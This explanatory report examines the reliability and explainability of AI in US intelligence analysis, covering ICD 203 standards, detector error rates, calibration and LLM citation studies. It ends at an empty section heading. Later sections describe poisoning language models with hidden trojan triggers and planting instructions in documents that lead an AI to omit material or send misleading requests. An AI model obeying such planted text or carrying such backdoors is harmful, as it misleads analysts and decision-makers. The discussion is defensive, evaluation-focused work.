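# Reliable and Understandable AI for US Intelligence Analysis

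## What do US intelligence analysts use AI for, and what standards must their work meet?

US intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to map satellite imagery, translate foreign-language material, summarise documents and answer questions about large collections of text. The CIA also plans to use it to help draft assessments for decision-makers. Agencies want these systems to be reliable and understandable. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task to a stated standard in real use, including when someone tries to deceive it. Understandability is how well a given person can tell what a system did, what evidence it used, and when it is likely to be wrong. The agencies already hold their human analysts to versions of both standards, under rules that date from 2007.

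The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. They include the CIA, which works mainly through human sources abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and studies imagery. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates their work.

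### From raw reporting to finished intelligence

In *ai and expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website, a counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk up to an enemy's missiles, so intelligence officers recruit people with access, photograph the missile sites from space and intercept messages. Analysts work out what this raw reporting means and write it up as finished intelligence, an assessment that colleagues have reviewed and that goes to decision-makers.

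*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) is the fullest public account of how AI might fit into that job. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation that argues for faster AI adoption, produced it with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, drawing on workshops the two held in Washington and Canberra in late 2023 and early 2024. In the report's description, an analyst first triages new reporting, weighing each item against the office's existing judgement on the subject. If something important has changed, the analyst settles on a central argument, picks the evidence for it and writes a draft. Other teams and agencies check that the draft reflects their current views, a step the agencies call coordination. Supervisors, editors and sometimes executives then review it. The finished product represents the view of the organisation, or of the whole IC, rather than the author's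 own.

The CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that pulls the agencies' views together, according to two US officials cited in The Straits Times article *‘Little lily pads’*. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully". Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August 2026, wants to restore ODNI's coordinating role, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Daily Beast article *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*.

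Analysts seldom learn promptly whether they were right. A company that filters spam can find out within a day which messages its filter misclassified. An analyst who assesses a foreign leader's intentions may wait years for the answer, or see only part of it, because the leader is hiding his intentions and may not have made up his mind. A warning can also change the outcome. If a government reads that an invasion is probable, threatens sanctions, and no invasion follows, analysts cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was mistaken. Some answers arrive too late to help. The United States established that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons only after it had invaded. This shortage of ground truth, meaning verified answers against which to score judgements, limits how agencies can test AI systems.

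### Detectors, language models and agents

The AI that analysts use, or soon may use, differs in what it produces, and so in what an analyst has to check.

Detectors and rankers sort material that already exists. A detector marks objects such as ships or buildings in an image, and a ranker orders intercepted messages by likely interest. The Special Competitive Studies Project documents one example, in which NGA worked with a company called Impact Observatory to produce AI-generated maps in almost real time. An analyst who doubts a mark can check the original image. Omissions are harder to catch because nobody looks at the items the software ranked last. Practitioners at the workshops also worried that analysts would learn less if filters removed all loosely relevant material, since reading it helps build their expertise.

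Language models produce new text, such as translations, summaries, answers and drafts. The CIA's generative chatbot for open-source (publicly available) material is the standard example. The analyst reads the model's account of the sources instead of the sources themselves, and can find an error only by going back to them. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, the models of 2024 invented plausible statements, reasoned poorly about causes, and could amplify biases in their training text.

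These weaknesses matter more for some tasks than others. Brainstorming requires less explanation from the AI, according to the workshop report. If an analyst asks for the ten most likely causes of unrest in a country, the answers need only be plausible, because she will investigate them anyway. The report also suggests that language models could help with structured techniques that analysts often skip because they take so long. One example is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares several explanations against the same evidence to find the best fit. Editing and review also looked promising, because participants considered them slow, though a core function.

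The participants disagreed about whether policymakers should be able to ask a model questions directly. Technologists saw this as a natural extension of letting policymakers search finished assessments. Practitioners objected that an answer generated from finished intelligence is a new piece of writing that no editor has reviewed, and that it would have to meet the same standards as the assessments behind it. The practitioners seem to have the stronger argument, because a model can combine sound assessments into a claim that none of them supports.

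Agents carry out several steps towards a goal and choose the steps themselves. In a hypothetical example from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an analyst wants more information about a foreign military facility. Her agent works out what is missing, sends requests to the units that run satellites and intercept signals, and drafts a cable asking the embassy to direct human collectors. An early error would pass into every later step, and the analyst might see only the final result. The public record contains no clear case of US analysts regularly using an agent, though the CIA has said it plans to use them.

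### The CIA's AI co-workers and its first AI-written report

In 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project found analytic managers banning generative AI or limiting it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. The CIA has since announced plans for much wider use. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms, as Defense One reported in *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They are to help draft key judgements (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for a person to examine. Ellis said, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," but that is hard to reconcile entirely with AI helping to draft key judgements, because a first draft has some influence on the final version.

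Accounts vary on when the AI co-workers will arrive. Defense One said they would come in the "coming years", while Semafor, in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), quoted Ellis as promising them on all analytic platforms within two years. He also said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico report, describes them as tests in areas including data processing and translation. The figure does not show how many of the projects analysts rely on or how well any of them works.

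The announcement that the CIA had produced its first intelligence report using AI drew the most attention, but news outlets describe the AI's role differently. Defense One says the agency used AI "to generate" the report, while The Decoder calls it fully autonomous. Semafor says that AI wrote it without human involvement, but later says that it "may be" the first report of that kind. "Generate" would be accurate even if a person had chosen the question, selected the sources and approved the text, as long as the software did all of the writing.

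None of the three accounts gives the report's subject, the model and sources used, the checks made or the recipients. The phrase "intelligence report" is also ambiguous, because the CIA issues some reports that pass on what a source said without assessing it. Automating one of those is a much smaller step than automating a finished assessment. No later public account appears to have filled these gaps by autumn 2026. The episode is evidence that the agency is willing to try automating reports, but the public accounts give no basis for judging the quality of the result.

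Other changes suggest that the agencies will use AI more widely. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), a trade-press summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 directed the agencies to buy and deploy AI faster. The NSA plans an AI mission centre, which is due to start work in October 2026 and be fully running in January 2027. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA has reorganised its digital directorate and opened a single office for dealing with companies, and that its director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

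The choice of supplier is also unsettled. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to lift restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. Ellis said that the CIA would spread its work across several vendors. The model behind an analyst's familiar interface could therefore change for reasons unrelated to its performance, and what she has learned about its mistakes might no longer apply.

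### Intelligence Community Directive 203

An AI co-worker that compares drafts with tradecraft standards would use those in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. Analytic tradecraft means the methods and standards analysts use to source, argue and qualify their judgements. Congress laid the basis for the directive in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. The act required ODNI to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft (Belfer Center, 2024).

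ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007 and replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended. The directive covers every analytic product in the IC, with adjustments for the product's purpose and deadline. Each agency must train its analysts in the standards every year and evaluate its products against them. A directive alone does not ensure independence from politics. Two former officials and a current one told The Straits Times that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House because they fear retaliation.

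The nine tradecraft standards, in plain words, tell the analyst to:

1. Describe how good the sources and methods are, including a source's access and motives, the age of the information and the chance of deception.
2. State how uncertain the main judgements are, and why.
3. Keep what the intelligence reports apart from what the analyst assumes or concludes.
4. Consider other explanations and outcomes.
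5. Address what the reader needs to know and what the findings imply.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first and the contrary evidence included.
7. Explain whether the judgement has changed since earlier products.
8. Make the most accurate judgement that the information allows, without dodging hard questions for fear of being wrong.
9. Use maps, charts or pictures where they convey the point better than prose.

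To follow the second instruction, analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms. The directive provides two sets of these terms and strongly discourages mixing them.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
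| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands differ in width. An analyst who thinks an event has a 57 per cent chance and one who thinks it has a 78 per cent chance both write "likely". The scale has no term for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to happen.

Analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, whether their confidence in that judgement is low, moderate or high. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the subject. *Probability Judgments and Confidence Levels* (National Intelligence University, 2024) illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries. An analyst could sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. The analyst could not sensibly call the invasion almost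 certain with low confidence, because "almost certain" means a probability above 95 per cent, which poor evidence cannot support.

Suppose, then, that an analyst submits this sentence:

> We have high confidence that Sylvania will probably attack Freedonia soon.

It sounds professional, and a reviewer should send it back. It puts a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which the directive forbids, because a reader may take "high confidence" to mean that the attack is nearly certain. "Soon" has no end date, so nobody could ever show the judgement to be wrong. "Attack" might mean a border raid or a full invasion. There is no source, no assumption and no alternative. A version that comes closer to the standards, with invented details, might run:

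> Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia within two weeks. Last month we judged an invasion unlikely. We have moderate confidence in our new judgement because satellite images show field hospitals near the border, and a source with direct access to the general staff, whose past reporting has proved accurate, describes orders to prepare. We have no reporting on whether the president has decided. We assume that Sylvania would not move hospitals for an exercise; if it would, an exercise is the more likely explanation. If Sylvania withdrew the hospitals, we would consider an invasion less likely. An invasion would endanger US citizens in the border provinces.

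The one sentence is now seven, and a reader can see which parts come from a camera, which from a person and which from the analyst's own reasoning. In two weeks, the reader can also compare the forecast with what happened.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

If a language model had produced only the first sentence of the revised passage, and Sylvania had invaded on the ninth day, the judgement would have been correct but would still have failed the directive. It describes no sources, does not separate evidence from assumption, and offers no argument. Before the invasion, a policymaker would have had no grounds for preferring it to a guess. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, points out that human analysts' finished products also usually omit the alternatives they considered and the source biases they weighed. A reviewer can ask an analyst about these, but a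 model's answer to the same question may be newly generated text that doesn't describe how it reached the judgement.

The Special Competitive Studies Project suggests that when a full explanation is unavailable, agencies could treat an AI system like a human source and judge it by its record, by spot checks and by whether other sources agree. This is reasonable where outcomes become known, but building a record requires verified answers, which are often missing for the questions that matter most to policymakers.

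The opposite failure is a draft that sets out its sources, assumptions and alternatives correctly but misreads the evidence. An analyst who gives an event a 70 per cent chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it does not happen, since about three in ten such events should not occur. The directive calls for the most accurate judgement possible from the available information. Even a well-written draft falls short of that standard if it treats an exercise as an invasion when the images clearly pointed to an exercise.

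When reviewers cannot yet know the outcome, they have to judge a draft largely by its reasoning, and language models make that harder. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight, because confident language and structured arguments imitate human reasoning. A model can learn the form of a good assessment from thousands of examples, and a draft in that form would appear to meet nearly every standard in the directive. The reviewer would still have to examine the evidence to determine whether the draft's judgement is accurate.

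## What makes an AI system reliable enough for intelligence work?

An agency that lets software sort messages or summarise documents needs to know how often the software will go wrong, and in what way, before analysts build judgements on its output. Testers find out by running the system on material whose correct answers people already know. They can measure five parts of reliability:

- **Error rates:** how often the system makes each kind of mistake.
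- **Calibration:** how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Consistency:** whether a repeated or reworded question gets the same answer.
- **Performance under distribution shift:** how well it works on data that differ from the data its developers built or tested it on.
- **Resistance to deception:** how well it works when someone is trying to mislead it.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. How well it needs to do depends on how the analyst uses the output.

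### Error rates when the target is rare

A detector can make a false alert, which is flagging an irrelevant item, or a miss, which is failing to flag a relevant one. Recall is the share of relevant items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. It depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all examined items that are relevant.

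Suppose an office collects 100,000 messages, of which 100 are relevant. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore finds 95 relevant messages, misses five, and produces 4,995 false alerts. About 1.9 per cent of the 5,090 alerts are real, so the analyst reads roughly 54 alerts for each relevant message she finds. If 10,000 of the messages had been relevant, the same detector would have produced 9,500 true alerts and 4,500 false ones, and about 68 per cent of its alerts would have been real.

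The detector is still useful in the first case, because it reduces 100,000 messages to 5,090 and keeps nearly all the relevant ones. But its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to what the analyst will experience, since a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate, compared with 95 per cent for the detector.

Many detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold, which the agency can adjust. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alerts. The table compares the setting described above with a stricter one, whose figures are invented.

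| Setting | Relevant messages found | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The loose setting finds 35 more relevant messages than the strict one but adds 4,895 false alerts, or about 140 for each extra message found. If an analyst needs a minute to dismiss a false alert, she spends about two hours and twenty minutes on false alerts for each extra relevant message. That much time is easy to justify for a message that warns of an attack, but hard to justify for a routine item about trade.

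The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the score is a trustworthy probability, the agency should flag an item when the probability that it is relevant exceeds:

> cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

When a miss and a false alert are equally harmful, the threshold for raising an alert is a probability of 50 per cent. When a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alert, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, and the agency should accept a very large number of false alerts.

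### The RAND report on measuring usefulness

This rule requires measuring the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss in the same units. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) doubt that intelligence agencies can usually do this. Their example is a missile warning system at a military base. A false alarm disrupts the day's work, while people may die after a miss, and they see no defensible way to add the two together. An agency still has to set a threshold, so it compares the two harms even if it never states the comparison.

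Ish and colleagues start from what happens to a system's output next, and on that basis they sort the functions of intelligence AI into four classes:

- **Evaluation support** helps managers judge the agency's own work, for example by scoring finished assessments for objectivity.
- **Automated analysis** changes or adds to the data, for example by transcribing, translating and summarising intercepted communications.
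- **Information prioritisation** directs analysts to the items most worth reading.
- **Collection support** helps decide what to collect next, such as where to point a camera.

One product can perform several of these functions. A chatbot that finds ten reports and summarises them does both prioritisation and automated analysis. An agency should test the two separately, because the chatbot can fail by picking the wrong reports even if it summarises them well.

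Prioritisation and collection support are easier to evaluate than automated analysis, because their mistakes waste analysts' time or sensor time, which an agency can count. A mistake in automated analysis may give policymakers a false picture, and the resulting harm to the country is hard to calculate. The RAND researchers suggest holding systems that write whole reports to the standards that human analysts must meet, but they wrote in 2021, before language models made it easy to imitate the form of a good assessment.

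For prioritisation, they built a model that avoids putting a price on a miss. It fixes the amount of time the analyst has and calculates how many useful items she will find. In their example, an imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and can review 100. If she picks at random, she finds one useful image every ten days. The agency can give her one of two systems:

| | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Useful images found in 100 reviewed |
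|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 3 |
| System 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | 1 |

System 1 flags about 206 images, of which six are useful, so an analyst with time to review 100 finds about three useful ones. System 2 flags about 101, of which only one is useful. System 1 is less accurate, but it gives the analyst about three times as many useful images. An agency that bought a system based on accuracy, or specified accuracy in a development contract, would end up with the wrong one. Ish and colleagues therefore want agencies to decide how analysts will use a system, and choose measures that reflect that use, before anyone builds it.

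The best setting also depends on how much time the analyst has. In the earlier example, if she can read only 160 alerts and takes them in no particular order, the strict setting gives her 60 relevant messages. The loose setting gives her about three, because the real alerts are scattered among thousands of false ones. If a larger team can read 5,090 messages, the loose setting finds 95. The strict setting finds about 62, since the team runs out of alerts after 160 and picks the rest at random. Under the RAND model, the best threshold is normally the one that flags exactly as many items as people can review. A staffing cut can therefore make a system badly tuned without any change to the software.

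For simplicity, the model treats every item as either useful or useless and assumes that the analyst chooses at random among flagged items. Software that listed the highest-scoring items first would reduce the penalty for flagging too many. The model also suits batches of reports better than warning systems, which must be ready to raise an alarm at any moment. Deciding what counts as useful is a harder problem. Developers will probably rely on a substitute such as analysts' own ratings, and a system trained on those ratings could learn to hide reports that analysts wrongly dismiss.

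The RAND researchers consider matching human performance, sometimes the only standard agencies set for a system, a weaker guide than it sounds. A person and a machine with the same error rate may fail on different images, the person in poor light and the machine in crowded scenes. If the important targets move at night, the two are not equally reliable. Software that checks every finished assessment for bias will also wrongly accuse more analysts than human reviewers who checked only a sample, even if its error rate is no higher than the reviewers'.

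### Calibration and the Brier score

An analyst can use a system's confidence scores to decide which outputs to check if those scores match how often the system is right. To test this match, called calibration, testers group answers by confidence score and compare each group's score with the percentage of its answers that were correct. If a system assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An analyst who trusted the 90 per cent figure would describe the system's conclusions as "very likely" when its record supports only "likely".

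The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities. For each answer, the tester takes the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so zero is perfect and lower is better. For this system:

> 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

A system that claimed 50 per cent confidence in every answer would also score 0.25, so overconfidence has cancelled the benefit of being right more often than not. If the overconfident system gave the same answers but claimed 70 per cent confidence, its score would improve to 0.21.

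A system that gets 70 of 100 answers right and claims 70 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't tell from those confidence levels which 30 answers are wrong. She also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. If the system instead claimed 85 per cent confidence in 80 answers, of which 68 were right, and 10 per cent in the other 20, of which two were right, it would still be calibrated and still get 70 right. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, would fall from 0.21 to 0.12, and the analyst could start by checking the 20 doubtful answers.

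### When the world differs from the test

All these figures describe performance on the test data. If an adversary introduces a new model of tank after the test, as in another of the RAND examples, the old error rate may no longer apply. An average can conceal the problem. If a detector finds 95 per cent of the familiar tanks but only 40 per cent of the new ones, and a fifth of the tanks are new, its overall recall is 84 per cent. A manager who sees only that average may find it acceptable, even though the system misses most of the new tanks.

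Sometimes the test data are unrepresentative from the start. Developers of spam filters have had trouble obtaining private email, so one of the larger public collections consists of messages from employees of Enron, a company that collapsed after a fraud. A filter that works on their messages may do worse on other people's. Intelligence agencies face a similar difficulty with secret material.

Testers can look for distribution shift by holding back data from a later period, another region or a different sensor, and reporting the results for each group separately. They also need to repeat the tests after deployment, because targets change their equipment, language and habits, and the supplier of a commercial language model may change the system.

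### Errors in language models

A detector's decision about an image is either right or wrong, but a summary may contain 40 claims, each of which needs checking against its source. The summary may cite a source that does not exist, or a real one that does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate failures. The distinction matters for testing because software can easily check whether a link opens, but a person has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim.

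Current models do much better on the easy check. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accountancy and consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. Its 130 questions required the models to combine several sources. Software extracted each cited claim and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

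For the leading commercial models, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77 per cent. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, but the sources supported only 48 per cent of its claims. At that rate, a report with 40 cited claims would contain about 21 that its sources did not support.

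In an experiment by Onweller and colleagues, AI models' citations became less reliable when the models did more research. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, although the links remained valid and relevant. The researchers think the models lose track of which information came from which source as material accumulates, but the experiment shows the decline more clearly than its cause. The result is a concern for agencies that want to use AI because they have too much to read.

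The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. A language model judged the claims, although people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it. It failed a claim if the source contradicted it, did not mention it or left the model uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have penalised models for sentences they never meant to attribute to that source. The agents searched the open web, whereas an intelligence system may search an agency's own holdings. Even so, the gap between working links and supported claims is too large for an analyst to treat a citation as evidence that somebody has checked the sentence.

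Language models can also give different answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Princeton researchers used 165 general research and reasoning tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it.

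One consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04, so the score falls steeply as soon as results vary. It does not reward correctness, so a model that fails every time gets the same score as one that always succeeds.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Many could complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. The models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

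The rewording measure may understate the problem for intelligence analysts. It divides a model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, so a model that got 70 tasks right each time would score perfectly even if they weren't the same 70 tasks. Two analysts who asked that model the same question in different words could receive opposite answers.

Calibration was the clearest improvement. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence after each task, and the ratings from recent models, particularly Claude models, matched their success rates much better than those from older models. On the general research tasks, however, the models had become no better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and some of the newest were worse. An analyst could therefore estimate roughly how many answers were wrong but would have little help identifying them.

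None of these tasks involved intelligence work, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one software set-up for each group of tasks. They argue that the required reliability should rise with the system's independence, and this still applies to intelligence work. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

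### Deception through the model

The Princeton tests excluded deliberate attacks, but intelligence agencies have to expect them. An adversary can tamper with the model or its inputs.

An attacker poisons training data by adding examples that teach the model something false or harmful. Some poisoned examples create a trojan, also called a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A ship detector might work normally except when a vessel has a certain pattern painted on its deck. Ordinary tests would not reveal the fault, because the test images would not contain the pattern.

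In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI to find and remove such trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's results and reviews outside research on how little access an attacker needs. In one experiment, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data, and three of the four attacks they tried survived the later training meant to make the model safe. One of the three changed what the model presented as true. Attackers who can access the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may not need to poison the data at all. Another group planted trojans by editing the weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

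TrojAI focused on inspecting models after training, since agencies often obtain models from others and cannot examine the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other test teams built collections of clean and trojaned models. They released some to research teams, who wrote software to tell the two apart, and kept others on a closed server to test that software. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, cybersecurity and, by 2024, large language models.

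The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast and worked best on small models, especially when the teams had clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful as the models grew.

Detectors often failed outside the conditions they were tuned for. One team's software did well on the third round of image classifiers but poorly on the second and fourth. Adapting detectors from images to language required substantial new work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

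False alarms also persisted, partly because clean models can accidentally develop weaknesses that resemble trojans. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. The base-rate problem applies here too, so if very few of the models an agency considers are trojaned, most of a detector's alarms could be false even when its error rate is low.

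The TrojAI programme's main detection score is of little help to an agency deciding whether to use a particular model. Early detectors were often right about which models were trojaned but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. TrojAI moved to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but the agency also needs to know how likely the model it is considering is to contain a trojan.

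Removing a trojan proved even harder. TrojAI scored each attempt by multiplying the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary ability that remained. A repair that eliminated 60 per cent of the attack's success and preserved 90 per cent of the model's ability would score 0.54. In the results that Reese and colleagues show for language models, the best entry scored 0.52. Two others left the models scoring about 25 per cent or lower on a general knowledge test, roughly the score expected from guessing on questions with four options.

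Reese and colleagues conclude that current repairs can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee a clean model, and they call large language models a "security crisis". They recommend several layers of defence, including checking where data and models come from, having specialist teams attack a system before its release, and monitoring it afterwards. The programme did not evaluate agents, advanced reasoning models or language models with more than about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which are the kinds of system agencies now most want to use. Suppliers of closed commercial models may also refuse to hand over the weights needed to inspect them.

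### Deception through the documents

An adversary could manipulate a model without tampering with it, by planting instructions in the documents it reads. Language models receive the analyst's request and the text of the documents as one sequence of words, and they do not reliably separate instructions from material to be summarised. An adversary could therefore hide a sentence in a web page telling any AI system to leave a certain company out of its summary, and an analyst who read only the summary would not know that anything was missing. If the system were an agent, a planted instruction might also lead it to send a misleading request to another office. Testers can put harmless instructions of this kind into trial documents and count how often the system follows them. Good results on reworded questions would not show that a system resists planted instructions, because rewording a question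 is not an attempt to take control of the system.

False material in open sources can mislead analysts even when an AI system works as designed. Suppose an adversary publishes an invented story and other websites copy it. The system may retrieve ten copies and summarise them correctly, but they may look like ten independent sources. If developers later collect the same pages as training data, the story could also affect the next model. To test how a system handles such material, an agency could add known falsehoods to a trial collection, some in many copies, and check whether the system traces the copies to a single origin or reports the claims as well supported.

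According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability. The PwC test only compares the claim with the cited page, so a report that accurately repeated a planted story would pass.

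## What does it mean to understand an AI system, and who needs to?

An analyst can learn from test results how often a system goes wrong, but she also has to decide what to do with each output. Suppose her agency uses software to search shipping records for cargo that could help a banned missile programme. The software flags a container of industrial pumps bound for Sylvania as suspicious, with a score of 80 out of 100. If she asks for an explanation, she could receive any of four things, because people call all of them "explainable AI".

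### Four meanings of "explainable"

The most direct way to understand an AI system is to follow its workings, and a model that lets a person do this is called interpretable. For example, screening software might add fixed points for a new buyer, an indirect route and a low declared price, then flag every container whose total passes a limit. An analyst can redo the sum by hand to see exactly how the system reached its score. This doesn't show her whether the points make sense, since a rule can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether models this simple are less accurate than complex ones.

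Many systems are too complex to follow in this way, so developers offer a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. For example, a chart might attribute most of the score to the ship's route. The chart offers a reason why the software flagged this container, but that reason may be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

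Provenance is the recorded path from an output back to the sources and processing steps behind it. For the pumps, it might lead to a cargo manifest, an entry in a company register and the software that translated the buyer's name into English. The analyst can open each record, and might find that the software mistranslated the name as that of a sanctioned firm. The records show her what went into the system, but not how much weight the model gave each item.

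Documentation describes the system as a whole, including the data its developers trained it on, how they tested it and where it fails. Developers often publish a short version called a model card. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, argues that intelligence professionals must know the training data, biases, confidence levels and failure modes of the proprietary algorithms they rely on. The analyst might learn from this documentation that the software raises many false alarms about small firms, but she still wouldn't know whether the pumps were a false alarm.

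### What the analyst, reviewer, decision-maker and overseer need

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows and wants to do. The paper lists questions that lead people to look for an explanation, including how the whole system works, what it just did in a single decision, why it didn't do something else, and what to do if it gets things wrong. At least four people might ask about the pumps, and their questions would differ.

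The analyst has to decide whether to spend an afternoon investigating the container. She needs the records behind the flag, the details that raised the score and any known weakness of the system that applies. It would also help to know what would have changed the result. If the flag disappears when she corrects the buyer's address, she knows the case depended on that address. Later she will have to defend her conclusion, and it won't be enough to say that the software flagged the container. According to *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, analysts must be able to explain the evidence for a claim and why they made a particular decision.

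The reviewer reads the analyst's draft and may never see the software, but needs to know whether the analyst has claimed more in it than the system found. A score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of missile parts unless testers have shown that the scores are calibrated. The reviewer also needs to know the provenance of the evidence. If the draft cites both the flag and a warning from a partner agency that ran the same software on the same manifest, the two are one piece of evidence.

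The decision-maker, such as a minister or a national security adviser, may have to ask another government to stop the ship. An attribution chart would be of little use to them. They need to know how likely the container is to hold missile parts, what other evidence supports that, and how much of the judgement would still hold if the AI system's flag were wrong.

Overseers usually review many cases together, after the event. An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from the inside, and the congressional intelligence committees examine it from the outside. They learn little from an explanation of one container. They need to know which version of the software ran, who approved it, how many of its flags proved correct, whether its mistakes fell mainly on firms from particular countries, and what analysts did with the results. Explanation methods cannot recreate this information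 if the agency did not record it at the time.

According to a 2019 ODNI strategy quoted in McMahon (2024), *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, an AI tool must be able to show its rationale to "both users and overseers". A tool could satisfy one group and fail the other, for example by showing the analyst a clear chart but saving no record for the inspector. Analysts also differ among themselves. In two studies, the National Intelligence University (2023) found that people performed better and engaged more with a task when they could choose how detailed the AI's explanations were.

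### NIST's four principles of explainable AI

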